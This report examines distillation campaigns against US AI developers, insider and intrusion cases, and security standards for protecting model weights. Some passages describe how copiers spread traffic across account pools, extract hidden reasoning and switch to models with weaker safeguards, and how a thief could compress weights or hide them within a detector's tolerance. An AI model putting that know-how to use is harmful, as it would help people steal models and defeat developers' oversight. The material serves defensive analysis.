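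The accusation makes more sense if "V3" and "R1" include later versions. DeepSeek updated V3 in March 2025 and R1 in May, and released V3.1 in August. Claude 3.7, for example, could have contributed to the May version of R1. Three models still fall outside the agencies' period, because GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September. Sonnet 4.5 could have contributed only to V3.2 or a later model.

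The dates also weaken the agencies' criticism of DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million. The agencies call the figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained by distillation. But the figure comes from the technical report on the original V3. Early OpenAI models might have contributed to V3, but most of the models on the list did not yet exist when it was trained.

The section on Moonshot also has problems. It lists GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released as an open-weight model, among the models Moonshot distilled. The agencies also say that Moonshot took "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Lambert thinks the timing makes it unlikely that Fable affected K3. Anthropic's September report mentions one distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos models, but the Moonshot campaign it describes in detail relied mostly on Opus. The agencies may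 have intelligence they can't publish, but the public evidence that Moonshot copied Claude is much stronger than the public evidence that Fable accounts for K3's capabilities.

Beijing did not address these details. Chan Ho-him (2026) of the Associated Press reported in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* that foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength". DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately answer the agency's request for comment. Two days after the advisory appeared, Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, knew of no company that had rebutted the details. This is odd, because DeepSeek at least could have cited the timing of events in its defence.

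### How much Chinese models owe to copying

The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is central. CNAS reasons similarly that well-funded companies in a competitive market would be unlikely to go to this trouble if they gained nothing from it. This is a good argument that copying is useful, but it doesn't show that copying is necessary, since companies also spend money on useful things they could do without.

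The volume of text is uncertain too. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimated that the February campaigns produced 150 to 400 billion tokens. CNAS compares that estimate with the 6.4 billion tokens that Epoch AI estimated for the fine-tuning of DeepSeek-R1. The agencies' "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" could mean closer to a thousand tokens per exchange. At that rate, 16 million exchanges would yield 16 billion tokens, slightly less than the 20 billion in one of Olmo 3's fine-tuning datasets. Even 16 billion tokens is enough to matter in fine-tuning, though most of them would have gone to MiniMax.

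In February Lambert judged that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model. That was reasonable then, but Anthropic has since counted about 80 times as many in a single fortnight. Lambert's broader argument, which has held up better, is that distillation helps most in an early stage of training, and that this stage matters less now that reinforcement learning contributes more to a model's final performance. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) similarly concludes that answers from frontier models are excellent for getting a student model to start reasoning, but that Chinese laboratories would not be badly hampered without them.

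Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that many of the most notable innovations, including reasoning models, came from companies with the most computing power. A company with fewer chips therefore has good reason to copy. Copying also saves its own chips, because the model being copied runs on American servers. But the company still has to run reinforcement learning on its own machines, and Chinese laboratories' published research shows that they are very good at reinforcement learning.

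Some companies probably depend on distillation more than others. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that independent laboratories would suffer most if distillation became impossible, since large technology companies have their own data. It gives Xiaomi as an example of a large company, but Xiaomi also appears in Anthropic's report, so having plenty of data evidently doesn't remove the temptation to distill. CNAS thinks China's industry for expert-written training data is too undeveloped to replace what companies now copy, though Interconnected expects the industry to develop in response to demand.

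A clean test of copying's effect would train the same Chinese model twice, once with the copied data and once without. CNAS notes that outsiders have neither the models nor the data, and that the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Benchmark results are also inconclusive. Chinese models come closer to American ones in programming and science than in abstract puzzles, which might reflect distillation or a decision to concentrate on skills that customers pay for. Epoch AI found some direct evidence that copying works, as it improved publicly available models on particular benchmarks. CNAS also quotes Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, who urged Chinese AI companies to end their "reliance on shortcuts".

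On this evidence, copying helps Chinese companies catch up faster in particular skills, especially programming and using software tools. The claim that copying is the core of their development is unproven, and their own skill at reinforcement learning is evidence against it.

### Whether the copying is theft in law

China's commerce ministry says that the accusations lack a legal basis and that distillation is a neutral technique developers everywhere use, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. The ministry describes the technique fairly, but that doesn't excuse false identities or stolen payment cards. American law offers developers several kinds of claim, and the strength of each depends on how the copier got the answers.

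The simplest legal claim is breach of contract, because developers' terms forbid customers to train competing models on the outputs. Developers have rarely enforced these terms. Lambert recalls American academics and open-model builders worrying about them in 2022 and 2023, but knows of no action against any of the smaller groups. A contract also binds only those who accept it. SenseTime bought some of its transcripts from intermediaries, so it may never have agreed to Anthropic's terms for those conversations.

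Fraud and computer misuse are more serious. CNAS says that using fraudulent credentials may be wire fraud and may violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against unauthorised access to computers. The case is especially clear if an API key was stolen. A company that pays for an account in its own name and breaks only the rule on training is in a much better position. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are entitled to obtain information from a computer don't violate the Act just by obtaining it for an improper purpose.

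Trade secret law protects information that is valuable because it is secret, if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Answers that a developer sells to millions of people hardly qualify. Hidden reasoning traces are a better candidate, since developers work to conceal them. The federal statute treats misrepresentation as an improper way to obtain a secret but permits reverse engineering, which a copier would say it was doing. Developers could cite *Compulife v. Newman*, a 2020 case in which an appeals court held that using a bot to take a large part of a database of insurance quotes could be improper, even though anyone could look up a single quote. This argument is harder to apply to a model, because a model has no fixed stock of answers from which to take a large part.

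Copyright gives developers little protection against this copying. American law requires a human author, so an answer generated entirely by a model is not copyrighted. OpenAI and Anthropic also assign whatever rights they have in outputs to the customer.

Winning in court might not change much. In December 2024 Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen access to OpenAI models, which its users used to make sexual deepfakes. The named defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom. CNAS warns that such operators can reappear under new company names. Export controls also have a gap, since the Commerce Department doesn't currently treat API access to a model as a controlled item. Placing a laboratory on the Entity List may therefore not prohibit an American company from giving it that access.

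### Detecting a copying account

A prompt used to copy a model can look like one that any business might send. Anthropic's example asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Anthropic concludes that someone is building a training set when hundreds of coordinated accounts send variations of such a prompt tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow skill. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent requests in synchronised patterns. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise vendors to watch for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, and for subscriptions with as much traffic as a large company would generate.

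Counting requests per account can be a poor way to detect copying. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign had nearly 3 million exchanges a day across more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account, which a programmer running several AI agents might also reach. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts, an average of fewer than six per account per day, which is fewer than many office workers send. Each account looks ordinary on its own, so a vendor has to find the connections between them.

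Honest customers can also resemble copiers. A law firm sorting a million documents will send the same template a million times, and a researcher testing a model will ask it thousands of difficult questions. SecureWorld warns that rules based on behaviour can both flag honest customers and miss copiers. Anthropic doesn't publish its detection systems' error rates in either of its disclosures, so customers can't tell how often Anthropic mistakes them for copiers.

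Even a seemingly accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if copiers are rare. Suppose 100 of a vendor's 100,000 accounts belong to copiers, and a detector catches 95 percent of them while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest accounts. It would flag 95 copiers and 999 honest customers. The vendor therefore needs further evidence before it bans anyone. Anthropic says it tries to trace suspicious accounts to a particular organisation, and that it can require users to verify their identity when it sees signs of abuse.

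Bans alone haven't stopped the larger campaigns. When Anthropic closed a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool. Vendors could make such moves less effective by sharing information. CNAS proposes that they exchange hashes, short digital fingerprints of suspicious prompts, as technology companies already do with terrorist material. Matching hashes at two vendors would suggest a common campaign without revealing the prompts themselves. The government would first have to clarify how this fits with the Stored Communications Act, which restricts what companies may disclose about their customers' communications.

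Developers also try to make captured answers less useful. Claude now summarises its reasoning, and since Fable 5.1 Anthropic has stopped new API accounts from altering earlier parts of a conversation, a common way to extract the full reasoning. Such protections can fail. Townsend (2026), in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*, reports that researchers found a weakness in the protection of OpenAI's reasoning traces. When protections work, copiers may switch to other models. Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's cyber skills after Anthropic's safeguards degraded the results. Its staff switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

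## Theft by intrusion and by insiders

Unlike distillation, stealing a model's weights, or the documents that explain how a developer trained them, requires breaking in or finding help inside the company. The public record of such thefts at AI developers is short, and much of it is accusations that no court has tested.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. The leaks of Meta's and Mistral's models are consistent with this, because both leaked through people the companies had given copies to. The main cases in the courts and the news in 2026 concern chip designs, a hidden recorder and the unauthorised use of a model. No one has shown in any of these cases that a frontier model's weights left the developer.

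### The Ding case at Google

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of stealing the company's trade secrets. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages to a personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages contained know-how for building AI data centres, including descriptions of Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together as one supercomputer. The jury's findings don't mention model weights.

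The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) describes fairly thorough precautions at Google, which logged file transfers, limited sensitive documents to staff whose work required them, and compared where employees badged in with where they logged in. Ding's job gave him legitimate access to the documents. He copied their contents into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them, which helped him avoid immediate detection. While still at Google, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and founded another, Zhisuan.

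Google caught Ding late, and partly by luck. In December 2023 it noticed him uploading more files, this time from China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Three weeks later, after Ding had resigned, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. It searched his network history only then, and found the earlier uploads, the oldest of which were from 19 months before. Security footage also showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge on days when he was in China. Ding had booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January 2024, and the FBI searched his home the day before.

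The jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires an intention to benefit a foreign government. His lawyer had argued that Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents (Bloomberg Government, *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*, 2026). In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions and upheld the others. He described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). According to Business Today (2026), the evidence did not establish that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government.

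On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one year minus one day in prison and two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Each of the seven remaining counts carried a maximum of ten years. Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

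The US government continued to act against Ding's business network in October, when it sanctioned Zhisuan, the start-up investor MiraclePlus and three partnerships connected with MiraclePlus. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) explains that the law behind the sanctions covers foreigners who take part in or benefit from a significant theft of American trade secrets. The government therefore didn't have to show that Ding meant to benefit Beijing, which it had failed to prove in court.

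After the January verdict, an FBI official called the case the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. The case is no longer proven espionage for a state, but it may be more worrying as an ordinary theft. A mid-level engineer, whose efforts the judge thought feeble, took Google's documents for almost a year without the company noticing. An employee trained and advised by an intelligence service would presumably do better.

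### The recorder at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder in a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room. Someone had concealed it in toilet paper and encrypted the recordings. The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) says that meetings in the room often covered unpublished research, product plans and OpenAI's dealings with government. The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who had joined the company in July 2025.

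Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to one count of secretly recording private conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the trial will begin on 20 January 2027. The judge is Chhabria, who overturned Ding's espionage convictions.

Prosecutors have not charged Alfozan with espionage, but they have alleged links to the Saudi state. ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026) describes a court filing in which they say that a member of the Saudi royal family repeatedly tried to recruit Alfozan and wanted him to join a Saudi AI initiative, and that a Saudi military official booked and paid for Alfozan's family to fly out of the United States after the arrest. Even if true, these allegations would not by themselves show that anyone in Saudi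 Arabia told him to plant a recorder.

OpenAI says it has no indication that Alfozan improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. That is reassuring for customers, but it does not cover what a recorder in a meeting room would normally capture, which is executives discussing which research had worked and what the company planned to do next.

An older and clearer case of a state using insiders at an American technology company involves Twitter. In 2019 the Department of Justice charged two former Twitter employees and a third man with acting as illegal agents of Saudi Arabia. According to the FBI, they obtained private data about dissidents and critics at the Saudi government's direction. A jury convicted one of the former employees in 2022.

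Insiders may steal for reasons unrelated to a foreign government. Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) covers a lawsuit in which xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accused one of its first engineers of stealing secrets about its Grok model to bring to its competitor OpenAI. According to xAI, the engineer admitted the theft in writing. In a separate criminal case, the Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* announced the indictment of three engineers accused of taking secrets from Google and other companies. Prosecutors say confidential data went to unauthorised locations, including Iran. We can't tell from the destination alone whether the Iranian government received or requested it.

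### Access to Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, news organisations reported that outsiders had gained unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview through a supplier's systems. Anthropic had made the model available only to selected organisations because of its skill at finding software flaws.

The reports describe intruders using the model, not copying its weights, so once the developer closes their access, they keep only the answers they have collected. Those answers could still include details of software flaws or material for distillation. The incident also illustrates that a developer that restricts a model to a few trusted organisations still depends on the security of all of them, and of any contractors they or the developer let in.

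### State intrusions at Microsoft

Governments have broken into companies as large and well defended as the leading AI developers. Microsoft is the most relevant example because it sells AI models as well as email and cloud services.

In 2023 a hacking group based in China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge logins and read email at the US State and Commerce departments, among other organisations. A signing key is a secret number that Microsoft's systems use to confirm that a login is genuine. The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel set up by the US government, concluded in 2024 that the intrusion should never have happened. Microsoft still didn't know at that point how the group had obtained the key.

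Later in 2023, Russia's foreign intelligence service guessed the password to an old Microsoft test account and used it to access the email of senior executives and of security and legal staff. Microsoft discovered the intrusion in January 2024, about seven weeks after it began. In March, Microsoft disclosed that the hackers had used information from the emails to access some of its source code.

Microsoft hasn't said that either group reached the weights of an AI model. The intrusions are evidence of what states can do to a company that serves AI models, but fears that states have used the same skills to steal weights are unconfirmed.

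### Why silence proves little

Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner's only sign of the theft may be a line in a log. Google had such log entries for 19 months before anyone connected them. Microsoft knew that the Chinese group had its key but couldn't work out how the group had obtained it.

A state that stole a model's weights would have good reason to keep the theft secret, because publicity would prompt the developer to improve its defences. The developer might also keep it secret, because an announcement could frighten customers and investors, and the government might want time to investigate. The public learned of the Meta and Mistral leaks because copies appeared on the internet, where an intelligence service would be very unlikely to put stolen weights.

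A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights, and that only one such theft in ten would become public. If no theft has become public, the analyst should lower the estimate to

(0.20 × 0.9) ÷ (0.20 × 0.9 + 0.80) ≈ 0.18,

or about 18 percent. If nine thefts in ten became public, the same silence would lower the estimate to about 2 percent. Both starting figures are invented, but the conclusion doesn't depend on them: silence is reassuring only to the extent that a theft would have come to light.

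The distillation campaigns are better evidence that Chinese companies do not have the weights. Alibaba would probably not have conducted 151 million exchanges with Claude if it could have run Claude on its own machines. The campaigns don't rule out that an intelligence service stole the weights and kept them to itself, since sharing them with Alibaba would increase the risk of discovery.

### How long the weights take to leave

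Size is one of the few advantages that a defender has. If an intruder has to send the weights out over a network, the time this takes is

transfer time = file size ÷ permitted rate.

A model with one trillion parameters (also called weights), each stored in one byte, takes up one terabyte, or a million megabytes. Copying it out over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection (125 megabytes per second) takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. An intruder who started at midnight could finish before the day shift arrived. If the defender limits outgoing traffic to 1 megabyte per second, the same copy takes a million seconds, or about 11.6 days.

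Such a limit still leaves room for a lot of text. At roughly four bytes per token, 1 megabyte per second is enough for 250,000 tokens every second. Images, audio and video need far more room, so a developer that serves them from the same machines has to allow more traffic out. The limit also has to apply to the combined traffic of all the machines that hold the model. A thousand servers with separate allowances of 1 megabyte per second could together release a terabyte in 17 minutes.

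A thief who compressed the file to a quarter of its size could exfiltrate it in about 2.9 days instead of 11.6. Fourfold compression is realistic, since *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* notes that companies commonly serve models at two or even four times compression. A thief willing to repair the model afterwards could compress it further.

The extra days help only if someone is watching. Suppose the defender has a 5 percent chance each day of noticing the intruder. The chance of noticing in time is 1 − 0.95^11.6, or about 45 percent, over 11.6 days, but only 14 percent over 2.9 days. A traffic limit therefore needs staff who investigate alarms and have the authority to shut a server down.

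A network limit also does not stop someone who can reach the machines themselves. Developers often rent computers in other companies' data centres, where they control the software but not the hardware. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026), in *CloakLM*, note that the finished weights stay in these computers' memory for long periods, and that people with access to the surrounding equipment may be able to read them. Their software scatters the weights across memory so that a raw copy is jumbled. They say that it is meant to make theft more expensive, and that it cannot keep the weights secret from an attacker who has taken over the serving software.

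### Looking for weights in the traffic

A defender can also check outgoing answers for pieces of the weights hidden in ordinary-looking text, which simple filters could miss. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) tested a way to do this in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*.

A language model picks each token partly at random, but the randomness comes from a starting number called a seed. A second, separately protected server that knows the seed can repeat the calculation and see which token the model should have picked. Checking an answer takes less computing time than writing it, because the second server can process the finished text all at once. If the answers differ from the expected tokens too often, either something has interfered with the first server or it has a bug.

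The comparison can't be exact, because tiny rounding differences sometimes cause two uncompromised servers to produce different tokens. The detector therefore has to tolerate some variation, and an intruder can try to hide information within that tolerance. Rinberg and colleagues measured how much could be hidden this way, using open-weight models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters. On the largest, the detector cut the information that could leave unnoticed to less than 0.5 percent of what the traffic might otherwise carry, which slows a theft by a factor of at least 200. With one terabyte of traffic a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

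A thief who needed 200 days to steal a frontier model might gain little, because Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by about that long. But fourfold compression would cut the time to about 50 days, and a model that old would still be well worth having.

The method has also been tested only on models far smaller than frontier models, and it needs a second server that is itself secure. An intruder who doesn't mind setting off the alarm can take as much as possible before anyone responds. Rinberg and colleagues present their detector as one part of a larger security system. One of them works at Anthropic, but the research does not establish that Anthropic or any other developer checks its traffic this way.

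Some defences are meant for use after a theft. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* favours forensic watermarks, which are hidden patterns in the weights that let a developer recognise a stolen copy. They are inexpensive and would help against a company that sold the model as its own, but they would do little against an intelligence service, because the developer would need to obtain the copy to examine it.

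### Why methods are harder to guard

None of this protects a training method. At about 3,000 characters a page, the 2,000 pages that Ding took would come to about 6 megabytes of plain text, which would pass through the 1-megabyte-per-second limit in six seconds. Even if the PDF files were a hundred times larger, they would take only ten minutes, and no monitoring system could treat every transfer of that size as an emergency.

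A thief may not need to transfer any files, because he can use what he learned on the job. The Wire China reported that at the Beijing conference, Ding showed investors a slide claiming he was one of fewer than ten people in the world who could build computing platforms of the kind he had worked on. He was selling his own experience at least as much as Google's documents. Google's employment agreement forbade him to keep confidential files or take a competing job while he worked there, and the company could lock his laptop and collect it from his home, but none of these measures could remove what he had learned.

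The law has a similar difficulty, because engineers may generally take their skills to a new employer but not their old employer's secrets, and someone who has spent years training models may not know exactly which is which. A file on a personal account is good evidence of theft, but a former employee who suggests the right experiment at a new company leaves no such evidence, and the new company may well have thought of the experiment anyway.

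Developers also can't restrict knowledge of their methods as tightly as access to their weights. Servers have to load the weights, but hardly anyone needs to copy them, so a developer can block nearly all its staff from doing so. Researchers, however, have to read, discuss and criticise a training method to improve it. Adding people to that work makes it more likely to succeed, but also gives a foreign government more people to try to recruit.

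## What it takes to keep a state out

The protection a developer needs depends on who is trying to get in. Most discussions use a scale RAND published in 2024. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It sorted attackers into five numbered classes, listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from exploiting outdated software to bribery and armed break-in, and estimated which classes could use each one. It then defined five security levels, each meant to stop the attacker class with the same number.

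| Level | Attackers it aims to stop | Their means for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access |
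| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber powers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, state resources |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, access built up over decades |

RAND says a system at SL4 "can likely thwart most" standard state operations, but for SL5 it says only that someone could "plausibly" claim the same about top-priority ones. Stopping most operations may not keep a state out, because it can try again. If a system stops 95 percent of such operations and ten independent ones target it, the chance that all ten fail is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent.

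RAND also lists the measures it considers the minimum for each level, but says the lists are not a compliance regime. A company that claims SL3 might therefore mean either that it has implemented the listed measures or that it believes it could stop a criminal syndicate. The scale covers only model weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added a parallel scale for training methods, and point out that a company might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its methods at level 2. Neither scale rates the protection of customers' prompts and files.

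### From SL3 to SL5

State attackers have large stocks of zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to the software's maker, so any single defence may fail without warning. RAND therefore recommends independent layers of security: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. The other main changes are as follows.

| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Staff use the weights through software that makes copying hard | Hardware limits how fast data can leave; reviewers get time to check it | Outside production use, weights stay on a network with no outside connection |
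| Hardware | Careful purchasing | Chips protect the weights even while running them; specialised hardware guards every external connection | Mathematical proof that key components work as designed |
| Buildings | Guards or locks at all times; regular sweeps for hidden devices | More guards; no personal devices near the machines | Supervision of everyone who enters; protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence |
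| Staff | A programme to detect insider threats | Occasional integrity tests; vetting of investors too | Personal protection for executives and people who handle sensitive material |
| Suppliers | Security that matches the developer's own | Only approved software, with records of how it was built | Software and hardware made in-house or by an extremely reliable source |

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a detailed design for the top security level, shows most clearly how such protection would hinder research. It proposes an "air-gapped" network, meaning one with no connection to the outside, containing smaller "weight enclaves" that hold the most sensitive models. Only tested and cryptographically signed code may run in an enclave, and interactive coding is forbidden. A researcher studying a model's internal workings usually tries a line of code, looks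 at the result and changes the line. Inside an enclave, every change would have to be tested and signed before it could run.

Each enclave must also fit inside one facility, and any transfer above its bandwidth limit must travel on encrypted disks. Training a model across several sites requires the machines to exchange updates frequently. Thiergart and colleagues accept that their rules may make such training infeasible, and suggest a speculative alternative: carrying the updates between sites once a day. A developer that could not make this work would be limited to the computing power of a single site. To reduce the effect on research, the design lets AI models run their own experiments in confined environments outside the enclaves, where code doesn't need full human review.

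Better hardware mainly takes time and money. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed on the value of confidential computing, in which the chip keeps data encrypted except while working on it, but in 2024 they judged the technology unready for production. Thiergart and colleagues still find gaps, since memory protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on the computer's main processor and chip makers' security plans exclude physical attacks. New features take years to design, so a developer has to ask for them long before it needs them. Some protections also slow the service. At SL5, the service should delay faster answers so that every answer takes the same time and attackers can't learn anything about the model from the timing.

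The buildings follow US intelligence agencies' rules for rooms that hold classified information. They have continuous walls, floors and ceilings, double-door entrances that admit one person at a time, and shielding against TEMPEST attacks, which reconstruct data from a machine's electromagnetic emissions. Wireless devices are forbidden. Researchers could work only from shielded offices, and a developer can't convert an ordinary office into a shielded one on short notice.

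Inside these rooms, at least two people with the highest clearance must be present at all times and must escort anyone without it, which takes up the time of the few people the developer trusts most. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impossible. Staff face further restrictions when the secret is a method, because a method can leak in conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the top levels to limit researchers' travel and communication as well as remote work.

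Stricter rules on suppliers would take away much of the open-source software that AI research depends on. The rules would guard against attacks through software suppliers, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' experts rated as feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. Thiergart and colleagues treat training data as another supply that someone could tamper with. They would quarantine all outside data until it passed screening, although they admit that no known screening reliably catches a sophisticated attack.

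There is no good estimate of how much all this would slow a developer down. RAND's experts agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely above SL3, especially over measures that reduce productivity. At the extremes, some thought the SL3 list was enough against every attacker, while others thought nothing could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

### Which levels are attainable

In 2024 RAND found that many organisations already had many of the measures for the lower security levels, but that reaching the top level, SL5, was "currently not possible." To reach it, developers would need new security technology and probably help from the national security community. RAND also thought that off-the-shelf products and standard industry methods could not feasibly defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

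RAND has since revised this judgement for data centres that only run finished models. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) concluded that companies or governments could build such centres to SL5 now, with proven technology. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts and connects them through data diodes, devices that let data flow in only one direction. Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, describe a similar approach with fixed software, no networking and very few people on site. They compare the data centre to a factory, and see limited benefit in adding controls to a general-purpose data centre.

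RAND recommends these centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because limited connectivity and fixed software make them unsuitable for many other purposes. Thiergart and colleagues' design is for developing models, training them and using them internally. It can't host a public API, because its network is air-gapped and an API needs a connection to customers. Neither design fits the service that most businesses buy, in which a frequently updated model answers requests over the internet, so RAND's 2024 judgement still applies to that service.

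### The standards so far

Ordinary security standards leave gaps in an AI data centre. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) reviewed the most widely used ones and found that they were not designed for AI training. They mainly cover traffic entering and leaving a building, for example, while a training cluster moves enormous amounts of data between its own machines, often too fast to inspect. The standards also give too little coverage to checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training so they can resume after a failure. A thief could take any of these copies. Three documents from 2026 are meant to fill such gaps.

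The most demanding standard is SL5, which Thiergart and colleagues wrote for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project founded in March 2025. Engineers from frontier developers, government specialists and data-centre companies contributed. The acknowledgements include OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, with a note that this doesn't mean they endorse everything in the standard. The task force published version 0.1 in March 2026 and updated it on 4 June. It counts 43 controls in the updated version, grouped into 10 families and written as additions to SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls.

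This first version of the standard is not binding, and it covers only what developers must plan years ahead, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. It is meant to let them reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and switch it on within six months of deciding to. The project's page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, predicts that without a change of course, developers will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5. If so, the protection would arrive too late for the standard's primary use case, a developer close to automating AI research.

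RAND has written a standard for SL3, which Jair Aguirre presented on 22 July 2026 at a National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) workshop. The agenda gives only a title, "RAND SL3 Standard". RAND defines SL3 as security that should stop criminal syndicates and insiders, but not an intelligence service's standard operations. RAND has no regulatory power, so its standard binds a company only if a law or contract adopts it.

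NIST's own draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (SP 800-239; Guo and Tomlinson, July 2026), compares AI data centres with scientific supercomputers and identifies the threats that are new or worse. These include model theft, poisoned training data and attacks in which one tenant of a shared machine breaks into another's work. The draft covers only the computing environment and leaves buildings, power, cooling, suppliers and staff to later work. It offers analysis and basic recommendations, meant as groundwork for future guidelines. Public comments closed on 25 September.

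SP 800-239 is voluntary for private companies, though it may be harder to ignore once it is final. The law firm Wiley notes in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* that federal procurement rules have already made other voluntary NIST publications, including SP 800-53, mandatory for contractors. A developer that wants to sell to the government could likewise be required to follow SP 800-239.

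### Help that only a government can give

Some SL5 measures need powers that companies lack. An employer can check references and criminal records, but it can't find out what an intelligence service knows about an applicant's contacts abroad. Thiergart and colleagues propose five levels of vetting, with interviews, intensive monitoring and restrictions after employment for the most trusted staff. They consider this the closest a private company can get to a government clearance, but leave open whether it is enough.

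In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who also led RAND's 2024 study, sets out what the American government could add. Intelligence agencies would report regularly on foreign plans to steal or sabotage AI systems, and key staff would get security clearances faster so that they could read the reports. Every quarter, the NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command would test important AI systems by attacking them with zero-days, physical break-ins and deception. Commercial testers also use deception and break-ins, but Nevo argues that they can't replicate state attackers' most advanced techniques. The government would also build and own full-scale SL5 data centres, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, and run them with industry, as it does the national laboratories.

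Competition gives developers a reason to want a government to impose the same security requirements on all of them. Nevo points out that a company that slows its research to improve security may lose ground to competitors that don't. Gekker and colleagues add that private companies can't conduct foreign relations, which any international agreement on AI security would require.

Government testing carries risks, however. The testers would learn how to break into the developer, and an intelligence agency that found a useful route might keep it for its own use. Nevo wants developers to fix critical findings quickly, but customers would have no way to confirm that the agencies had reported everything. Foreign customers have the most reason to worry. RAND warned that weights are much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services have a history of operating on their own soil.

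Governments also lose secrets. The 2017 WannaCry attack used a hacking tool stolen from the NSA and infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries, according to figures RAND cites. A detailed list of a developer's security weaknesses would be just as attractive to thieves, and the developer would have to trust the agencies to protect it.

Government vetting would give officials a say in who may do AI research, and a rejected researcher might never learn the full reason. Government-owned data centres would give officials more control, since the owner could decide who may use the models inside. British MPs already fear losing access to American AI at short notice, and government ownership would give them more reason to. Threat intelligence is the easiest help for a developer to accept, because it can act on a warning without disclosing its staff files or weaknesses, or handing over its machines.

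### Cheaper attacks

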